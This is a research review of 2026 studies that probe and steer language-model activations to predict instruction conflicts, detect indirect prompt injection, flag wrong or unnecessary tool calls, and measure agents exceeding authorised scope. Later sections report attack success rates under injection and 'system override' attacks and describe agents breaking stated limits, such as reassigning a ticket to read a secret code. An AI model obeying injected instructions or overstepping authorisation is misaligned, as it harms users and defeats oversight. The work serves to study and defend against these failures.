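A text classifier can often tell whether two instructions conflict. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) tests two classifiers on 100 conflicting and 100 compatible pairs of instructions. DeBERTa, a small model that compares sentences, classified 87.5% of the pairs correctly, and GPT-5 mini classified 89.5% correctly. The reported rates imply that DeBERTa missed one conflict and wrongly flagged 24 compatible pairs, while GPT-5 mini missed 12 conflicts and wrongly flagged nine compatible pairs. The text monitor in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) reports a conflict only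 if obeying the latest message would violate an earlier instruction of higher rank, so a reported conflict also means that the earlier instruction should take priority. System messages rank above user messages, which rank above tool output.

An instruction's rank doesn't help resolve a conflict when both rules are in the same system message. Yan, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Diagnosing Live Within-Policy Instruction Conflicts in LLM Agents with Witnessed Resolution Profiles*, searched six published system prompts for rules that could conflict. One prompt for a coding agent included a rule to refactor inefficient code and another not to modify the code if a requested feature already existed. A request for an existing feature in inefficient code triggers both rules. Models obeyed both rules in only 35.4% of the 13,335 trials where two such rules applied. There were no matching trials without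 a conflict, so some of the failures may come from rules that are hard to follow on their own. The trials where models obeyed both rules also suggest that some of the apparent conflicts could be resolved.

### Swapping the operator's and the user's instructions

Balp-Straffon and colleagues, whose labels record which instruction won, ran each of their 41 pairs under four conditions:

- **A:** The system message contains one instruction, and the user message contains only a task.
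- **B:** There is no system message, and the user message contains one instruction and the task.
- **C:** The system message contains one instruction, and the user message contains the opposite one and the task.
- **D:** The user message contains both instructions and the task.

Conditions A and B test whether a model can follow the instructions when nothing conflicts with them. All eight models did so at least 94% of the time, so inability explains little of what happens in condition C. The experiment also ran each pair with the instructions swapped, because otherwise a model that prefers writing prose would seem to obey whoever asked for prose. With 50 tasks, and 25 combinations of wording in condition C, each model received 114,800 prompts.

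Condition D is there because a model may favour an instruction for its position in the prompt, whoever gave it. Balp-Straffon and colleagues subtract this effect to get the System Authority Delta:

SAD = (rate of following the system message in C) − (rate of following the first instruction in D)

The rate in C here comes from the plainest wording only. For example, a model might follow the first of two instructions 40% of the time when both are in the user message and 85% of the time when the first one moves to the system message, giving a SAD of +0.45. A negative value means moving the instruction to the system message made the model less likely to follow it.

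| Model | SAD | Responses in C that comment on the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.45 | 4.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 | 0.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +0.19 | 15.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.02 | 34.3% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −0.03 | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.15 | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.26 | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.29 | 5.9% |

The last column is some evidence of whether a model detects the conflict, although a model may detect a conflict that its response doesn't mention. Gemma 3 27B's responses mentioned the conflict most often, yet putting an instruction in the system message gave it almost no extra weight. This may be because the model's input format puts the operator's text in the user's turn rather than in a separate system message. Gemma 4 31B's responses seldom mentioned the conflict, and that model gave the system message the most weight.

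### Predicting which instruction will win

Llama 3.1 8B followed the system message in only a tenth of its conflicts, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues could predict which ones from the activations at the last token of the prompt. Balanced accuracy was 0.81 for the difference of means, 0.92 for logistic regression, and 0.97 for the difference of means with the covariance correction.

Some of this accuracy can be reached without activations, because the model follows certain instructions far more often than others. A classifier given only the pair, the two wordings and which instruction was in the system message scored 0.80. The plain difference of means adds almost nothing to that baseline, and the best probe adds 17 percentage points.

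Even those 17 points may be an overestimate. The metadata classifier is a logistic regression that adds up a separate effect for each of these facts, so it cannot learn that different arrangements favour the operator in different pairs. For example, if a model nearly always writes prose, the operator wins by asking for prose and loses by asking for JSON. A classifier that could learn a separate effect for each combination of pair and arrangement would be a stricter comparison.

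The best probes scored 0.951 on Qwen2.5 7B and 0.930 on gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.750 and 0.770 from metadata. But both of those scores come from tokens the models had generated. Qwen's comes from the last token, when the response is already complete, so it does not measure prediction.

The probes also transferred poorly between categories of conflict. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues fitted a probe on one category and tested it on another, balanced accuracy averaged 0.50 for Qwen and 0.56 for gpt-oss-20b. Within a category, it averaged only 0.68 and 0.65. The high overall figures are therefore not evidence of a single, general representation of "the operator wins".

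### Why accurate probes can point in different directions

The three probes for the same outcome found substantially different directions. In Llama, cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.02 between the plain and the corrected difference of means, 0.07 between the plain difference and logistic regression, and 0.30 between the corrected difference and logistic regression. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.01.

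A toy example with two entries shows how this can happen. Suppose the activations for "operator wins" exceed those for "user wins" by 4 on average in the first entry and by 40 in the second. Within each class, the first entry has a standard deviation of 1 and the second of 20, and they vary independently. The two directions are then

difference of means: (4, 40)

with covariance correction: (4/1, 40/400) = (4, 0.1)

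The plain and corrected directions have a cosine similarity of 0.12, so they are about 83 degrees apart. If the entries follow a normal distribution, the plain direction classifies 84% of cases correctly and the corrected one 99%. The second entry contains the larger difference but also most of the noise, so a good classifier gives it little weight. Real activations have thousands of entries, so accurate probes can differ in many more ways.

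### Steering towards the operator

A probe's direction can also serve to change the model's behaviour. Balp-Straffon and colleagues added a direction v to Llama's activations during generation:

h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength. The experiments used four of the pairs: JSON or prose, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and "Hello" or "Greetings" as the first word. They counted only intact responses, because one setting appeared to raise compliance to 0.276 while 98.3% of its output was stuck in repetition.

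Without steering, Llama followed the system message in 13.2% of intact responses. The best steering direction was the average of four logistic regressions at layer 12, one for each pair. It raised compliance to 39.5% at a strength of 5 and to 53.0% at a strength of 7. When each regression was used alone at a strength of 5, compliance was only 11% to 26%. The corrected difference of means separated the outcomes best on the same four pairs, but steering with it raised compliance to only 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition.

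The toy example suggests why the best separator might steer badly. To turn a typical "user wins" activation into a typical "operator wins" one, we would have to add (4, 40). Adding the corrected direction changes almost nothing but the first entry. The probe's score changes a lot, but if later layers respond mainly to the second entry, the model's behaviour will hardly change. This can't be the whole explanation, because logistic regression also gives noisy entries little weight, and the average of four regressions worked. Averaging may have kept what the four pairs had in common. A single regression fitted on all the pairs together steered less well, which Balp-Straffon and colleagues attribute to the pairs with the largest differences dominating it.

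Even the best direction did not give general control over whether the model followed the operator. Compliance exceeded 0.65 in six of the eight arrangements. It reached 0.85 when the operator asked for prose and the user for JSON, but steering had practically no effect when the operator asked for JSON and the user for prose. Some successes were also superficial. One response counted as present tense even though the model had switched to the future tense, because the checker mainly looked for past-tense verbs.

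### Appeals to authority and consensus

People can also claim priority within a single message, for instance by citing an expert or a majority. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) compares such claims with the system message in Llama 3.1 8B. Each of the 120,000 prompts contains two incompatible demands, such as at least ten sentences and fewer than five. In one version, one demand is in the system message and the other is in the user message. In the other three, the user message contains both and attributes them to a chief executive and an intern, the journal *Nature* and a personal blog, or a majority and a minority of professionals. The labels record whether the response obeyed the higher-ranking demand, the lower-ranking one or neither.

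Linear probes at the last token of the prompt predicted this outcome with an AUROC above 0.89 in all four versions. Zeng pools the three outcomes into one figure, which can be well above 0.5 even without information from the activations. For example, if the outcomes occur 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, a rule that always outputs those frequencies would have a pooled AUROC of 0.80. The distance from 0.5 therefore overstates what the activations contribute. The outcome may also depend on the type of demand, as it did for Balp-Straffon and colleagues.

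The three probes for social claims were similar to one another, but their cosine similarity with the probe for system messages was near zero or slightly negative. This fits the model's behaviour, since it obeyed social authority far more often than it obeyed the operator. However, the prompts' different layouts could also explain the low similarity, and probes for the same decision can differ for the reasons above.

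Zeng also tried to measure whether the model detects a conflict. For each demand, the method adds up how much its tokens raise or lower the score of the response's first token through attention. Zeng counts a conflict as detected if one demand raises the score and the other lowers it. This happened in 25.6% of prompts with a system message and 16.4% of those with a majority and a minority. Among the detected conflicts, the operator's demand raised the score in 10.9% of the first group, and the majority's demand raised it in 71.7% of the second. The measure shows that the two demands have opposite effects on one token, but not that the model represents them as incompatible, because compatible instructions could also have opposite effects.

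To steer the model, Zeng subtracted the average activation for system-message prompts from the average for majority prompts, hoping to give the operator some of the majority's influence. The resulting direction did not distinguish who had asked for what. In one test, the operator and user disagreed about how often to use the word "like". Steering pushed Llama to repeat the word regardless of which of them wanted repetition, once 339 times in a nonsensical response. Zeng interprets this as stronger instruction-following regardless of role. It seems at least as likely that steering damaged the model's output, since the evidence is a handful of examples and a random vector of the same length also shortened responses in one test.

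### Detecting a broken instruction

In *Combating Instruction Conflict via Energy-Driven Latent Conflict Detection*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small nonlinear network to check a response after it is generated rather than predict it. The network takes as input the final-layer activation of the last token and the average over the whole response. An example is labeled positive only if the user instruction conflicts with the system message and the response violates that message.

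With a threshold that caught 95% of violations, the false-positive rate ranged from 2.7% for Mistral 7B to 35.1% for Phi-3. On kinds of conflict absent from the training data, it ranged from 10.3% to 45.0% across the five models. The training data has a likely confound, because the normal examples leave the user message empty while the conflicting ones contain a second instruction. A response's activations depend on everything before it, so the network could do well just by detecting the second instruction. Testing it on conflicts in which the model obeyed the operator would settle whether it detects violations or only the presence of a second instruction.

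An operator with many rules would prefer a single probe that detects whether a response satisfies its instruction, whatever the instruction is. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, looked for a representation that such a probe could read in three small models. Their nine tasks range from exact word counts to sentiment. None of the tasks includes conflicting instructions, and the labels record only whether the response did what the prompt asked.

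They found little sign of a general representation. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe fitted on all nine tasks together had an average accuracy of 0.72 across layers and positions, while the nine specialised probes averaged 0.76. The gap was larger in the two smaller models. Some probes transferred to related tasks, but others were of little use outside their own. Rocchetti and Ferrara also removed the directions that one probe relied on and measured how much another probe suffered:

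normalised drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 0.5)

For example, a fall from 0.9 to 0.7 counts as a drop of 0.5, because the probe lost half of its performance above chance. Removing the general probe's directions had little effect on most of the specialised probes, so those probes had mostly relied on other information.

Rocchetti and Ferrara also infer that models monitor their compliance while writing and do not plan it beforehand, since probe accuracy was near 0.5 before the response began and between 0.85 and 0.95 during it. Their design cannot support this inference. They collected the responses in advance, some from other models and some from existing texts, and used a correct response to one prompt as the incorrect response to another. As with the RAGTruth answers, the activations before the response are the same for a given prompt whether the response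 is correct or incorrect, so accuracy had to be near chance. Balp-Straffon and colleagues let the model write its own response and could predict the outcome before it began.

### When principles collide

Developers also give models broad principles, such as honesty and helpfulness, which can conflict even when formatting instructions don't, as when a user asks for a glowing review of a cousin's café that the user has never visited. In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) studied conflicts among ten such values in five models. For each request, they wrote two system messages, one giving priority to each of the conflicting values. The labels record whether the response followed that priority. Another model, Kimi K2.6, scored how well each response preserved the two values, and Che and Wu left out responses with nearly equal scores.

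They asked whether different conflicts share a common structure. In the simplest version, every value has a number λ, and every activation has a position z on one shared axis. The predicted margin between values i and j is

m = (λᵢ − λⱼ) × z

If honesty's number exceeds helpfulness's by 0.9, and privacy's exceeds helpfulness's by 0.5, then honesty's exceeds privacy's by 0.4. This subtraction gives a probe for conflicts between honesty and privacy without labelled examples of those conflicts. Such probes had a mean AUROC of 0.69 to 0.81 on finished responses, depending on the model. Che and Wu calculated the AUROC separately for each order of priority, so a probe couldn't score higher by detecting which system message was used.

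With labels for that pair, they could also predict violations before the response began. Their AUROC was 0.79 to 0.88 in three Qwen models, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for a text classifier. That classifier only counts words, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a language model could predict violations by reading the same prompt.

The shared axis mainly separates helpfulness and user autonomy from the other values. Predictions were weaker for conflicts between two protective values, such as fairness and privacy, and the method put honesty and privacy in the wrong order when it used only a limited set of pairs. Much of the axis may therefore reflect whether the model will do as the user asks or hold back. Most of the signal remained after Che and Wu removed a direction associated with refusing, so the axis doesn't reflect refusal alone.

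Steering gave clearer results than in Zeng's experiment. Che and Wu steered Qwen2.5 7B towards each of two opposing values and compared the results. Between the two, the judge's margin, which runs from −100 to 100, shifted by an average of 42.8 points with directions constructed without labels for the pair, 59.0 points with directions that used such labels, and 3.2 points with random directions.

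### Instructions inside tool results

An agent may also read an email or web page containing instructions from someone with no authority over it. This is known as indirect prompt injection. When the injected instructions conflict with the user's request, the user's request clearly takes priority.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, tested whether linear probes can detect injected text from the hidden states of eight models, from Qwen3.5 2B to Kimi K3. They labeled each point at which the agent was about to respond as positive if the latest tool result contained injected text, so a positive label means that a conflict was present, whether or not the agent went on to obey the text.

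The probes were fitted on eight combinations of task environment, attack and system prompt, then tested on 16 combinations in which all three were new. AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979, but these figures are slightly inflated because they use each model's best layer on the test data. Fitting on a single combination still gave 0.944 for GLM-5.2, and a probe for Qwen3 8B scored 0.965 on two other benchmarks. The probes also remained accurate against attacks that an automated search had refined until they succeeded, so the injected text could be detected even when the agent obeyed it.

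Dong and colleagues call this a gap between knowledge and action. A decodable signal is weak evidence of knowledge, since the activations must contain some trace of the model's input. The models' written reasoning is better evidence. In 634 cases that the probes flagged, Dong and colleagues found two main kinds of failure. Either the reasoning never mentioned the risk, or it identified the risk but this did not constrain what the model did next. When the reasoning did contain an effective defence, the attack failed 92.9% of the time.

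They then used the probe as a trigger. When its score passed 0.5, they inserted a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning, and they kept this up for the next three turns. The table shows how often attacks succeeded and how often the agents completed ordinary tasks without an attack:

| Defence | Qwen3 8B: attacks | Qwen3 8B: tasks | Qwen3.5 27B: attacks | Qwen3.5 27B: tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
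| None | 47.2% | 65.6% | 34.6% | 92.4% |
| Reminder in every tool result | 18.2% | 68.0% | 0.1% | 89.0% |
| Warning in reasoning, every turn | 3.6% | 54.3% | 0.0% | 82.4% |
| Warning in reasoning, after the probe's signal | 2.9% | 69.1% | 0.0% | 89.7% |

The warning stops most of the attacks with or without the probe. Using the probe avoids giving the warning when there is no attack, which preserves the agent's ordinary work. For the larger model, a reminder in every tool result works almost as well and needs no access to activations.

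It is also unclear what the probes detect. Dong and colleagues mention a warning, from an audit of 80 agent runs, that injection probes can learn shortcuts in their data. They also asked each model how far it agreed with 128 statements about its situation and compared the answers with the probe's scores. The statement "Prompt-injection risk is present" was never the best match. For Qwen3 8B, the best match was the statement that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond. A probe that detects directives would work well on this benchmark, but it could also raise an alarm when a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in an email.

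## Benchmark experiments on tool-call errors and tool need

An agent can make bad tool calls even when no one is attacking it. It may invent a tool, put the wrong date in a booking, or search the web for something it could have answered itself. Several groups have trained probes on such calls, using labels for whether a call was wrong, unnecessary or risky, but not for whether anyone authorised it. A benchmark that compares each call with a reference call would mark both an unauthorised deletion and a misspelt city in a weather query as wrong, so its labels wouldn't train a probe to distinguish the two. Labels for authorisation have to come from runs in which someone has set limits on what the agent may do.

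### Wrong calls in the final layer

*Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) covers five kinds of error. The model may call a tool that doesn't exist, choose one that doesn't suit the request, pass invalid arguments, or leave out a required argument. It may also bypass the tool, for instance by working out a loan repayment itself instead of calling the calculator. One classifier covers all five, so its score doesn't indicate which kind occurred.

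To label the calls, they took conversations from Glaive, a public collection of tool calls, removed the reference call from each and had the model write its own. They counted a call as wrong if its function name or arguments differed from the reference after some tidying of the format. They acknowledge that this rule can mark a call as wrong even when it does the same job as the reference.

The classifier takes three inputs from the model's last layer: the activation at the first token of the function name, the average activation over the argument tokens, and the activation at the closing bracket. It is a small neural network with a hidden layer of 512 units, so its success wouldn't show that correct and wrong calls are linearly separable.

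The classifier's accuracy was 86.4% for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, 74% for Qwen 7B and 73% for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures depend heavily on how often each model's calls were correct. A rule that passed every call would score 76% for GPT-OSS-20B and 83% for Qwen 7B, the latter more than the classifier's 74%. Balanced accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.75 for the three models. The GPT-OSS-20B classifier caught only 53% of the wrong calls.

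A simpler method did better on GPT-OSS-20B. Healy and colleagues ran the agent three times on the same request and flagged the call if the answers disagreed. This caught 79% of the wrong calls with almost no false alarms, and its accuracy was 95%. The classifier's recall of 0.86, which Healy and colleagues describe as higher, averages over correct and wrong calls, so it isn't directly comparable to the 79%. The classifier does need less compute, because it uses activations the model has already computed, while repeated sampling requires running the agent several times.

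### Eighteen models on one leaderboard

Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, ran a much broader test with linear probes. They gave 18 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, 750 tasks each from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public benchmark in which a program checks every call against accepted answers. They sorted the responses into seven categories: correct calls, wrong values, wrong data types, missing parameters, invented tool or parameter names, unnecessary calls, and syntax errors. Wrong values are the hardest of these errors to catch by ordinary means, because the call runs normally and nothing in the log looks odd.

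They dropped four models that made too many errors, which left 14. For each model, they recorded the activation at the last token of the finished call in every fifth layer. They then fitted a logistic regression on 70% of the calls and tested it on the rest. Most models reached an AUROC above 0.80 in most layers. The probes did best in the middle to late layers, so the final layer, which Healy and colleagues used, may not be the best one to use. AUROC was about 0.06 higher for the four 70-billion-parameter models than for the nine with around 8 billion.

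An operator would still get many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 90% of errors, the false-positive rate in the later layers averaged about 34% for the largest models and 50% to 60% for the 8-billion-parameter group. If 100 of 1,000 calls are wrong, that threshold with a 34% false-positive rate gives 90 correct alarms and 306 false ones.

Programming language is also a possible confound in this benchmark. Of the 750 tasks, 600 are in Python and 150 in Java or JavaScript, and the published accuracy rates are far lower on the latter for all the models. Qwen3 8B got 25 of the Python tasks wrong (4%) and 59 of the others (39%). A score that only detected the programming language would therefore predict this model's errors with an AUROC of 0.78, and between 0.68 and 0.79 across the 14 models. Most of the probes did better than that, so language can't fully explain their scores, but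 it could account for much of them.

A similar problem affects one of the study's side results. Probes reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95 on Llama 3.1 8B, but 0.72 to 0.83 on Hermes 3, a version of the same base model trained specifically to use tools. However, almost four fifths of Llama's errors were wrong data types, compared with under a third of Hermes's, and one frequent and uniform kind of error is probably easier for a probe to learn than a mixture.

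### Transfer to unseen kinds of error

A probe could do well on BFCL by learning a separate sign for each kind of error, in which case it would miss any kind that it had never seen. Yeats and colleagues tested this by dividing the errors into two groups:

- **Group A:** wrong values, missing parameters and syntax errors.
- **Group B:** unnecessary calls, invented names and wrong data types.

They trained a probe to distinguish group A from correct calls, then tested it on group B and a fresh set of correct calls. For Qwen3 8B, the training set had 43 errors and 333 correct calls, and the test set had 41 errors of other kinds and the remaining 333 correct calls. If the probe had learned only what a wrong value looks like, it should do little better than chance on group B. They also ran the reverse, training on group B and testing on group A.

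AUROC was above 0.75 for many of the models in both directions, and 0.05 to 0.1 higher for large models than for small ones. Probes on the middle layers of the large models transferred slightly better than probes on other layers. Yeats and colleagues conclude that the probes detect something about correctness in general. No other experiment on these benchmarks gives better evidence that wrong calls share a signal, because the probe was not trained on the errors it was tested on.

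The errors are of six kinds, but in most of the models the experiment mainly tests whether a probe trained on wrong values recognises wrong types, and vice versa. Both are mistakes in filling in an argument. For Qwen3 8B, group A consists of 41 wrong values, one missing parameter and one syntax error, while group B has 31 wrong types, seven unnecessary calls and three invented names. A second division of the errors gave similar results, but it also separated wrong values from wrong types, so it largely repeats the first. Unnecessary calls made up less than 1% of responses in 12 of the 14 models, far too few to establish that a probe transfers to them.

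A probe could also transfer between groups by detecting the programming language. Since 59 of Qwen3 8B's 84 errors are in Java or JavaScript, both groups must contain many of these, and a probe that learned to associate Java with errors in group A would score higher in group B as a result. Repeating the transfer test within Python would settle this, but the benchmark would need more tasks because Qwen3 8B made only 25 Python errors.

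### Token entropy as a rival

Before choosing each token, a model computes a probability for every candidate. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is between them:

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

The sum runs over all candidate tokens v. H is near zero when one candidate has almost all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more candidates. Averaging H over the tokens of a tool call gives a score for the whole call. Computing this score requires no training, labels or access to the hidden layers.

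In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) compared this score with linear probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out office, banking, travel and messaging tasks over several steps. They trained the probes only on benign runs, then tested them on held-out tasks with no attack and with three kinds of attack. Entropy had the higher AUROC in all 12 comparisons:

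| Condition | GLM 9B: probe | GLM 9B: entropy | Qwen2.5 7B: probe | Qwen2.5 7B: entropy | Qwen2.5 14B: probe | Qwen2.5 14B: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.699 | 0.718 | 0.621 | 0.799 | 0.695 | 0.736 |
| Prompt injection | 0.676 | 0.723 | 0.642 | 0.819 | 0.702 | 0.763 |
| System override | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.575 | 0.782 | 0.431 | 0.758 |
| Tool poisoning | 0.711 | 0.733 | 0.642 | 0.799 | 0.731 | 0.759 |

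Under system override, the probe for Qwen2.5 14B scored below 0.5, so it tended to rate wrong calls as safer than correct ones. This was the only case where the probe's disadvantage remained statistically significant after correction for all 72 of Bhandari and Lingthep's comparisons, which also covered two other measures of uncertainty and a second performance metric. Even a gap of 0.18 could fall short of significance, because the benchmark has fewer than 100 tasks and calls from the same task tend to resemble one another.

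The attacks explain less of the result than the study's title might suggest, because the probes were already weak on benign runs and entropy already outperformed them there. Prompt injection and tool poisoning barely changed the probes' performance, and only system override made all three clearly worse.

Entropy can't score the 311 steps where the agent should have called a tool but didn't, because there are no call tokens to average over. A probe can still score these steps, but Bhandari and Lingthep left them out of the comparison, which therefore covers only the errors that entropy can score. Entropy would also miss errors that the model makes confidently.

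### Why the probe results differ

The BFCL probes mostly scored above 0.80, and the AgentDojo probes never did better than 0.731. The experiments differ in nearly every choice that could matter:

| | Glaive | BFCL | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | Last | Every fifth | Last |
| Tokens | Function name, arguments and closing bracket | Last token of the finished call | Last token of the prompt, before the call |
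| Classifier | Small neural network | Linear probe | Linear probe, usually one for each step |
| A wrong call is one that | differs from the reference call | fails the benchmark's checks | doesn't match the reference at that step |
| Test data | Same source as the training data | Same source, or unseen kinds of error | Unseen tasks, with and without attacks |

Token position seems the most likely cause. In the last layer, the model uses the vector at the end of the prompt to choose the first token of its response, and the mistaken date may come 20 tokens later. The probe on AgentDojo therefore had to predict an error before the model had written it. The vector at the end of a finished call can contain information about every argument, and an entropy score can also cover the whole call. The probe was thus at a disadvantage in the AgentDojo comparison because of where it was applied, not because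 it used activations. Using the last layer probably weakened the probe further, given the pattern Yeats and colleagues found.

The training set was also small, with 1,027 benign examples, or about 340 per model. A fifth of the tasks were held out each time, and the remaining examples were usually divided among separate probes for each step. Each of these probes had to fit thousands of weights from its share of the examples, whereas each BFCL probe had 525 training calls.

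The labels may also contribute to the low scores on AgentDojo. The label for each step depends on a reference sequence, but a task with several steps often allows more than one sensible order. An agent that reads the calendar before the email could be marked wrong even if either order works, and no signal inside the model would show which order the benchmark's makers preferred. This would hurt entropy as much as the probe, so it would not explain why the probe did worse.

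The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. Yeats and colleagues report no entropy baseline, and Bhandari and Lingthep didn't try middle layers or finished calls, so it is still unknown whether a well-placed probe would beat entropy on the same calls. An operator should try entropy first because it takes so little compute.

### Whether the task needs a tool

Some tool calls are well formed but unnecessary. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, found that Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, such as naming the capital of France. They define a task as needing a tool if the model fails it when forced to answer without one.

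Linear probes predicted this label from the activations at the last token of the prompt, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 in six models. Some of the hard tasks contain trillion-scale numbers or questions about invented events, so a probe could rely on these visible signs of difficulty. But AUROC stayed between 0.83 and 0.96 within each of the three difficulty levels, so the probes detect more than difficulty level. When Sun and colleagues used the probe's prediction to choose an opening sentence for the model's response, such as "I need to use a tool for this question", tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points.

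Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, use a stricter version of the same label, under which a model needs a tool unless it answers correctly in ten out of ten attempts. Linear probes predicted need fairly well in arithmetic, where a long expression looks difficult, but less well on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions whose wording gives little hint of their difficulty. This supports the suspicion that the probes partly detect how hard a question looks.

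In 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems, the four models called a calculator they didn't need or failed to call one they did. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of these mismatches to a gap between knowing whether a tool is needed and acting on that knowledge. They argue that the probe direction for needing a tool is nearly perpendicular to the one for calling a tool at the point where the model chooses its next token. But this is poor evidence of a disconnection, because Balp-Straffon and colleagues found equally unrelated directions among accurate probes for the same outcome. Cheng and colleagues also point out that in most of the mismatches the need probe was right and the action was wrong. However, they treat the probe's output as the model's own belief, even though they trained the probe to match the true need. The more accurate such a probe is, the more mismatches it places in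 the "knew but didn't act" category, whatever the model believed.

The probe is useful in either case. Forcing Qwen3 8B to follow the probe on whether to call a tool reduced its mismatch rate from 41.6% to 9.4% in arithmetic and from 30.5% to 19.9% on TruthfulQA.

### The risk of the next call

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) train one probe for tool need and another for tool risk on agent runs from an Nvidia dataset. Both probes average the activations of the last 32 tokens before the agent acts and read them through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features, many of which can be described in words. The need probe was right in 75.3% of steps for GPT-OSS-20B and 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 81.8% and 81.0% for probes on the plain activations. Tatsat and Shater accept the lower accuracy because an auditor can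 inspect the features behind an alarm.

In replayed runs by GPT-OSS-20B, the agent failed to make 34.2% of the tool calls it should have made. The probe flagged about three quarters of these missed calls, roughly the same share as it flagged among all steps that required a tool, so it was no less sensitive when the agent had failed.

The risk probe classifies the next call as low, medium or high risk, with an accuracy of 90.3% for GPT-OSS-20B and 88.5% for Gemma. The classes are again very uneven, and labelling every call low-risk would score 88.8% and 86.7%. The counts for high-risk calls are more informative than accuracy, and here the probe identified 49 of 69 for GPT-OSS-20B and 61 of 89 for Gemma. On BFCL, without retraining, its predictions matched the expected level in fewer than half of the cases. In one stock-trading task it rated all five steps as high-risk, including two that only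 looked up an order and an account.

That example suggests the probe reacts to the subject of the conversation, and the features it relies on most for Gemma concern passwords and logging in. The labels come from groups of keywords, so sending an email is high-risk and a search is low-risk, no matter what the user wanted. The probe would therefore flag an email that the user dictated, but treat the data overreach that Yan describes, such as an unrequested look at bank transactions, as a low-risk lookup.

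### What a request requires

A probe for scope would need some representation of what the user asked for. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, come closest to this by probing the request before any tool is involved. They sort requests into eight classes using three yes-or-no questions: does the request need outside information, does it need further processing such as a calculation, and would it change anything in the world? For "What is Cristiano Ronaldo's current club?", only the first answer is yes, while for a request to find this month's utility bills and pay the largest, all three are.

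Linear probes at the last token of the prompt got all three answers right for 92.5% to 94.8% of 920 test requests across four models. Classifiers that used only the text reached 83% to 86%, so much of the task can be solved from the wording alone. Choo and colleagues then wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One, for example, mentions a report called "Current Stock" but already contains the number it asks for. On these requests, accuracy fell to 58% to 62% for the probes and 36% to 39% for the text classifiers.

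The same models did much worse when asked to classify the requests in words, getting 54% to 69% entirely right. However, they saw only four examples, while the probes had learned from 1,600. The gap also nearly disappears on the question that matters most for scope, which is whether a request would change anything in the world. Llama 3.1 8B's probe was right about this 99.2% of the time, and its stated answer was right 98.0% of the time.

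In principle, a monitor could compare this readout with the agent's next call. If a developer asks why a page loads slowly, the request requires no change, so an edit would not match it. Choo and colleagues didn't test agents or permissions, and they label requests by their literal verbs, so "find a hotel" counts as requiring no change even if the user hopes to end up with a booking. A policy may also forbid a change that the user explicitly requests. The probe would then correctly classify the request as requiring a change, but its output wouldn't indicate that the agent must not make it.

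## Observed agent runs and the scope of actions

In September 2026, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it did not reliably keep to what users had authorised. *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reported the decision on 29 September. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". OpenAI was already testing for this kind of problem, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the previous model, has a section on obeying restrictions.

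Since the tool-call benchmarks don't label authorisation, researchers study scope by running agents under stated limits and recording which actions cross them.

### Labelling a violation

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 tasks in which an agent tests a website's security and has to find a secret code. The agent can reach the code only by doing something its instructions forbid, so an agent that submits the code must have acted outside its scope. In one task, the agent has an ordinary helpdesk account and must check whether that account can read a restricted ticket. The agent is allowed to try opening the ticket, but the attempt fails. A hidden page would let the agent assign the ticket to itself and read the code, but the instructions forbid changing who owns a ticket.

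Eight models attempted each task six times with a scope, which makes 1,440 runs. In 227 of them the agent submitted the code. The other runs aren't necessarily clean, since an agent can cross the boundary and get an error, or find the code and decide not to submit it. Caldwell and colleagues therefore had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read each of these runs in full and cite any call that broke a rule. A run counts as a violation if at least one call does:

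Y = max(y₁, y₂, …, y_N)

Here y_k is 1 if call k crosses the boundary and 0 otherwise. A forbidden call counts even if it fails, but merely considering one does not.

The judge found 331 more violations. In 46 of these runs, the code appears in a tool's output, which proves that the agent crossed the boundary. The other 285 depend on the judge's reading. An expert who checked 100 runs without seeing the verdicts agreed with 36 of the 50 violations the judge had reported and found none in the 50 runs it had cleared. If the same share holds for all 331, about 240 are real, and a check of the final deliverable would have missed about half of all violations.

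The judge's errors also affect comparisons between models. Let m be the share of runs in which the agent submitted the code, q the share of the remaining runs that the judge flagged, and f the share of clean runs that it flags by mistake. As the audit found no missed violations, the corrected violation rate is

R = m + (1 − m) × (q − f) / (1 − f)

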